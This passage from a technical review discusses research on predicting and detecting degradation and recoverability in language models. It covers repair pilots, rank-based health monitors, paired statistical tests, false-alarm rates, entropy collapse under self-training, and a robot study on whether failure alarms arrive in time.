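Before the main repairs, Dhoka and colleagues also ran 21 short pilots of 30,000 to 300,000 tokens and used them to predict how far each ability would recover. Their predictions for mathematics were badly wrong. They predicted that Qwen and SmolLM2 could gain at most 10 and 4 points of retention respectively, but both gained far more. They predicted that Llama would recover fully at 4.48 million tokens, but it reached 58 per cent.

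The curve that the researchers fitted shows why. After x tokens, the gain is

a(1 − e^(−x/τ)),

where a is the most the model can regain and τ sets the pace. When x is small, this is close to ax/τ, so a short pilot reveals the ratio of a to τ and very little about either. Take two invented models, one that can regain 90 points slowly (τ = 3 million) and one that can regain only 10 (τ = 300,000).

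| Repair tokens | Gain of the slow model | Gain of the nearly stuck model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 300,000 | 8.6 points | 6.3 points |
| 4,480,000 | 70 points | 10 points |

The pilots used 60 test questions per ability. If the intact model gets half of them right, the scores of these two models differ by less than one question after 300,000 tokens.

Repairing Llama by training only its last three layers worked about as well as training small add-on weights throughout the network, but for the other three models it left average retention 5 to 18 points lower. A single short pilot of each method was enough to identify the better one every time. A developer can therefore use short pilots to compare repairs, but shouldn't use them to conclude that a model is irrecoverable.

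The trials may still overstate recovery. The mathematics repair data came from the training half of the same collection as the test questions, so the models may have relearned that particular style of problem. Fine-tuning also taught answer formats that the intact models handled poorly, and on one test Llama ended at 149 per cent of its original score. Dhoka and colleagues counted any recovery above 100 per cent as 100.

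### Do internal measurements escape the limits of output tests?

Tests that examine a model's internals can in principle tell the cases apart. A model's weights and the repair procedure together determine its chance of recovery, so if two models have different chances under the same procedure, their weights must differ. The two-weight models with identical outputs are easy to tell apart by the gradient, which shows how strongly training would push the weights. Its size is 0 at (0, 0) and 2 at (1, 0).

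In practice, an evaluator has to summarise billions of weights in a few numbers, and two models with the same numbers can still differ in recoverability. Even a test based on the size of the gradient can misclassify a model. At (0.01, 0.01) the gradient's size is only about 0.03, so a cut-off of 0.1 would class that model as stuck, although ordinary training brings it to the target within 40 steps.

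Mahran makes the same point about probes, which are small programs trained to read some distinction from a model's activations. Finding the distinction shows that it is there, but failing to find it doesn't show that it is absent unless the probe preserves all the information in the activations. Evaluators can therefore confirm surviving knowledge in a failing model more easily than they can rule it out.

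Many proposed measurements concern rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a network's activations vary. Researchers often take a high rank as a sign that the network can still learn. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, prove that a network can have a high rank and still be unable to learn a new task. One network of this kind receives 100 different inputs and has a distinct internal feature for each of 98 of them, but no active feature for the other two. Its final-layer weights are zero, and its rank is 98 out of a possible 100. If the new task requires different answers for just those last two inputs, gradient descent makes no progress at any learning rate. A sufficiently wide, randomly initialised network would, with high probability, remove nearly all of the error in one step.

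The rank measures fail here because they ignore the task. Wang and colleagues propose a measure called optimization readiness, which combines the strength of the gradient on the new task with its reliability. They prove that it gives a lower limit on the improvement from one training step. On two small benchmarks, it was more accurate than the rank measures at ordering checkpoints by their ability to learn, in some tests with only 1 per cent of the validation data. But it needs labelled examples of the task, and the guarantee covers only one training step, while a repair may take thousands.

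Measurements can also disagree with each other. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) compares several on the same image-recognition runs, including a count of nearly inactive units, which is similar to the count of dead units. One measure of rank put the training methods in the right order on one benchmark, but on another it disagreed with a measure of the largest stretching effect of any layer, though earlier work had linked both measures to plasticity.

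### A rising number on a failing model

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) reports the most thorough test of rank as a health monitor for language models. Its main measure, RankMe, applies the formula for predictive entropy to the directions in which the activations vary, and converts the result to an equivalent number of equally strong directions. An evaluator runs a fixed set of texts through the model and computes RankMe from the last layer's activations. Each round of measurement took about seven seconds on a model with 600 million weights.

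Wang damaged the model in several ways. Training it repeatedly on the same eight examples raised its loss on unseen text by 75 per cent, yet a version of RankMe rose from 813 to 878 and a related measure nearly doubled. A test that treated falling rank as a sign of damage would have rated the worst model as the healthiest. Training at too high a learning rate also damaged the model, but lowered that version of RankMe.

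Wang then built a monitor that tracked five internal measures for movement in either direction. Wang split each of three healthy runs into one healthy continuation and three damaging ones, set the alarm levels using the healthy continuations of two runs, and tested them on the third, repeating this until each run had been the test run. The monitor detected all nine damaging continuations within 10 to 60 training steps, but it also raised a false alarm on every healthy continuation. It detected damage earlier than a simple check of loss on unseen text in only one case, by ten steps.

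In this experiment, an output score gave better warning than the internal measures, though the internal measures helped distinguish overtraining on repeated examples from the other kinds of damage. The experiment did not include the case where an internal measure would be most useful, in which the model's loss stays level while its ability to recover declines.

None of these studies has validated an internal measurement as a predictor of recovery in the largest current models. Experiments with the mean PCA distance and the detector of spurious forgetting extended to models with 14 and 32 billion weights, but did not establish either as a reliable predictor. Researchers have so far tested the rank monitor and optimization readiness only on much smaller networks. Outsiders can't validate these measurements on models whose developers keep the weights private.

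### Getting more from repeated output tests

Better statistics can make output tests much more sensitive. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compare a model with its earlier version question by question, using McNemar's test (1947). They ignore questions that both versions get right or both get wrong. If the model's accuracy has not changed, each remaining question is equally likely to be one that only the old version gets right or one that only the new version gets right.

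Suppose that accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 80 to 78 per cent because the model gets 40 questions wrong that it used to get right (b = 40) and 20 right that it used to get wrong (c = 20). A comparison that treats the two scores as independent would find a difference of only about 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. The paired test looks only at the 60 questions whose results changed. If each were equally likely to change in either direction, 40 or more would change from right to wrong only about 0.7 per cent of the time, so the test detects a decline. Kübler and colleagues found that with enough questions they could attribute a drop of 0.3 per cent to real degradation.

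Detecting small faults still requires large tests. Anthropic's routing fault, in its early weeks, could have lowered accuracy by only about 0.6 points. A test would need about 17,000 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a drop if a tenth of the answers flipped between right and wrong for other reasons. Kübler and colleagues treat that rate as typical for models optimised to run faster. They suggest leaving out questions whose answers seldom flip, and they halved one large benchmark this way while keeping most of the questions whose answers did flip.

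The method makes a test more precise without widening what it covers. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the difference between precision and coverage with models that lost accuracy during long conversations. The accumulated conversation caused the loss, not damage to the weights. The researchers tracked the coherence and stability of the replies, which an operator can measure without knowing the right answers. As the models failed, their replies stayed coherent and grew more alike, so an alarm set to trigger when those scores fell would not have gone off.

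### Why most alarms can be wrong

Rare faults produce many false alarms even with a good test. Suppose that 2 per cent of models are degraded, and that a test catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 10 per cent of healthy models. Among 1,000 models:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 degraded models | 18 | 2 |
| 980 healthy models | 98 | 882 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 16 per cent, are correct. A developer who discarded every flagged model would lose more than five healthy ones for each degraded one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would make about 65 per cent of alarms correct. Applying a second test with the same error rates to the flagged models would leave about 16 degraded and 10 healthy ones flagged, making about 62 per cent of alarms correct, but only if the two tests' errors are independent.

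Repeating a check makes a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a healthy model has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks (1 − 0.95²⁰). Monitoring several quantities at once also raises the chance of a false alarm.

Comparisons between warning systems are therefore fair only at similar false-alarm rates, since any system can catch more failures by going off more often. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (Mullett, 2026) applied this rule to warnings of collapse in systems that reuse their own output. To qualify, a detector had to flag between 3 and 7 per cent of the healthy cases. None qualified, including Mullett's own, which gave no alarms in its main setting.

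The data came from two stock-market crises and a simulated film recommender, so they provide little direct evidence about language models. For those, Mullett only checked that figures read off a published graph of model collapse moved in the expected directions. The acceptance rule is also odd, because it rejects detectors for having too few false alarms. On the recommender data, the detector that came closest to qualifying flagged just 1.4 per cent of healthy cases, but its real weakness was catching only 11 per cent of the collapses. The market data had just 38 healthy cases, so a detector had to flag exactly two of them to qualify. No one has tested the entropy alarm from the silent collapse experiments in this way, and it went off in a run that never collapsed.

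### Whether a warning can come in time

An accurate warning may still come too late to act on. Khanh and Hoa, in a separate paper also called *Entropy Collapse* and revised in March 2026, argue that in some systems none comes at all. They model self-training with the rule

new p(s) = (1 − β) p(s)^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T) + β/N,

where p(s) is the probability of word s, N is the number of words, β is the share of outside data and T is the sampling temperature. A temperature below 1 favours words that are already likely. Variety survives if T is above 1 − β and collapses if it is below, so with 10 per cent outside data the boundary is 0.9. As a developer lowers the temperature towards the boundary, entropy gives no sign of trouble, and then the stable level of variety drops abruptly. A tiny language model with a vocabulary of 50 showed a similar jump.

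Khanh and Hoa conclude that monitoring entropy gives no advance notice and that late repairs fail. The first claim is about approaching the boundary. Once a system has crossed it, the collapse takes many rounds if the crossing is slight, and entropy falls along the way, so a monitor could still detect the decline in progress. The second claim doesn't hold for every repair in their own model. If the developer resets the temperature to 1, the rule becomes

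new p(s) = (1 − β) p(s) + β/N,

which moves every probability towards an even spread by a fraction β per round. With 10 per cent outside data, 22 rounds close 90 per cent of the distance (0.9²² ≈ 0.10). The collapse is irrecoverable only if nobody may change the temperature.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (*RESCUE*, October 2026) measured directly whether alarms come in time to help. They studied simulated robots in trouble, for example after dropping a block out of reach, rather than models with damaged weights, but their method is a recovery trial repeated at many moments. They saved the full state of each run every few steps, restored it later, and tried different responses from the same point. They counted a moment as recoverable if the estimated chance of finishing the task in the remaining time was at least one half.

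In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 had any moment from which the robot could recover by carrying on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted manoeuvre, which involved pausing, sometimes letting go, and backing away. But with two deliberately weakened versions of the controller, the manoeuvre reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 and from 51 to 41. In eight of 20 failures that the researchers examined more closely, recoverability under the manoeuvre rose and fell over time, so it could return after being lost.

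When the robot's only option was to carry on, every monitor tested usually raised its alarm after the last chance to recover had passed. These late alarms don't necessarily show that the monitors were poor, because that chance tended to come early. With one of the controllers, an alarm at a random time would also have been too late in about 73 per cent of recoverable failures.

They also worked out how many false alarms an operator could tolerate if each alarm restarted the run. They treated one reset as equivalent to the time taken by ten typical successful runs. In 1,000 runs with one controller, about 137 would fail. One monitor caught 88 per cent of failures and stopped them 87 steps early on average, which saved time equivalent to about 11 resets. Each false alarm was equivalent to losing about 1.24 resets, since the robot had to restart a task that it would have finished. The time saved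 would therefore offset about nine false alarms among the 863 successful runs, or 1 per cent. The monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25 per cent, so using it was worse than never intervening.

Even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would have beaten doing nothing only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful runs. Sending the robot into the scripted manoeuvre instead of resetting it cut the losses by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor clearly beat doing nothing in the main tests. With the weakened controllers, which failed more often, one monitor clearly beat doing nothing in three of six evaluations, and its advantage was largest where 34 per cent of runs failed.
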